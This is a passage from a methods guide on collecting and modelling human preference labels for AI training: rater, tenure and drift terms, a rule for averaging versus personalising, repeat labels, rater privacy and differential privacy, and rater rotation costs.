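**2. Fit one preference model with terms for the rater, tenure and date.** For rater i in session s and week t, the chance of choosing A over B, leaving out ties, is

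sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + z × (u_i + c(s) + g(t))).

Here z is the difference between the two responses on a feature such as length, u_i is the difference between rater i's taste for that feature and the average, c(s) is the effect of experience, and g(t) is the change in everyone's taste since week 1. Both c(1) and g(1) are zero. Tenure is multiplied by a feature because on its own, like a rater's baseline, it would cancel out when the two responses are compared. A fuller model would have several features, a session effect for each rater and a term for the tendency to click on one side. Separating c from g requires assuming that cohorts are alike, so everyone joins on the same terms.

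**3. The developer checks whether dropout explains the tenure term.** They compare the first-session answers of people who stayed with those of people who left, then refit the model using only people who completed all four sessions. If c(s) changes substantially, the original estimate partly reflected who stayed.

**4. The developer chooses whose preferences to train on.** To represent current users, the developer sets c to zero and g to its value in the latest week. Practice may help raters judge factual errors, so for those it can be better to keep the experienced raters' answers as they are.

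**5. Testing on unseen raters and later dates.** If accuracy falls only for new people, the model has probably learned the habits of the raters it was trained on. If it falls only in the last two weeks, tastes or responses have changed. To test personalisation, the developer fits u_i for each unseen panel rater from the first two sessions and predicts the last two, leaving out the hidden repeats. The key comparison is with the same model when u_i is set to zero.

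**6. Decide whether to average, personalise or ask again.** Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule based on two quantities, the share of people with no preference and the lasting disagreement V. With A scored as +1, B as −1 and "about the same" as 0, V is the average product of one rater's two answers minus the average product of two different raters' answers. If these averages are 0.40 and 0.10, V is 0.30. Using the thresholds of 0.15 from their synthetic tests, the developer would

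- ask again, perhaps with a clearer question, if more than 15% choose "about the same"
- personalise if fewer do and V is above 0.15
- average the answers if both are low.

A sensible extra condition is that personalisation must also have improved predictions in step 5, since a stable disagreement is of little use if the model can't predict who is on which side. The thresholds are arbitrary, and a developer for whom personalising is expensive should set the second one higher.

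The rule works for types of comparison but not for individual comparisons. When both quantities are 0.13 from their thresholds, Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee of a correct decision with 95% confidence would require about 9,100 repeats and 36,000 single labels for one comparison. The guarantee is cautious, and their synthetic tests used only 512 single labels and up to 64 repeats per comparison, but the plan has only ten repeats for each shared pair. Grouping the 100 pairs into four types, such as tone or length, gives 250 repeats per type and measures V to within roughly 0.13. That is enough to distinguish a V of 0.02 from 0.35, but not from 0.15.

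### Are repeats a waste of money?

Repeats are mostly wasted if a developer only wants an average. But the waste is small, because replacing the plan's 1,000 repeats with new comparisons would reduce the standard error by at most 2.5%. Without repeats, the developer couldn't tell a divided public from an undecided one. Other researchers can also use the repeats if the project releases them. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on manipulation and persuasion in teenagers' communication, includes 749 pairs of labels that the same raters gave to the same texts at the start and end of the work, which researchers can use to study how the raters changed.

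### Rater codes and privacy

A project can link a person's labels without publishing a name. The method in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* needs only a code showing which labels came from the same person. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that randomised codes with approximate time stamps usually carry little risk, although it is referring to medical professionals who agreed to take part. People who judge answers about religion or politics reveal more about themselves. The developer can keep exact times internally, release only the session number and the order of the labels, and store the list connecting codes to names separately.

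Free text poses a greater privacy risk than the codes. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 redacted interviews in which scientists had mentioned published work. An AI model with web search identified the publication in six of them. Prompts that raters write about their own lives may contain similar clues, and a code that links 32 such prompts to one rater makes the clues easier to combine. A public release could leave out the raters' own prompts and written explanations, or include them only after a separate check and specific consent.

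Formal privacy guarantees become harder to provide as each rater gives more labels. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on one person's answers, and smaller values of its parameter ε give more protection. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse the simplest method, which randomly flips labels. To protect all m labels from one person, it keeps each with probability sigmoid(ε/m). At an ε of 1, a single label is kept 73% of the time. If the person gives 20 labels, each is kept only 51% of the time, and together they carry about one seventeenth as much information as the single label.

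Their alternative averages each rater's influence on a training step and adds noise to the result. Its error bound falls as raters give more labels, and in tests on sentiment and summarisation the method outperformed others with the same kind of privacy guarantee. A developer who promises this level of privacy can still use returning raters, but not by flipping their labels.

### Does rotation throw away trained raters?

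Replacing raters adds to the cost of training. At $20 a person, keeping the plan's panel members for eight sessions instead of four would cut the number needed from 500 to 250 and save $5,000, or 19% of the panel's cost. But the panel's labels would be equivalent to 39% fewer independent labels on a question where ρ is 0.05, so replacing raters after four sessions is the better value.

If training costs $200, the formula gives about 62 labels per rater, which would justify nearly eight sessions. Retired raters can also move to work where personal taste matters less, such as checking facts. With a ρ of perhaps 0.005 for that work, the formula gives about 63 labels per rater even at the $20 training cost. A project could therefore keep its most careful raters for factual checks while still recruiting new ones to judge tone, length and format.
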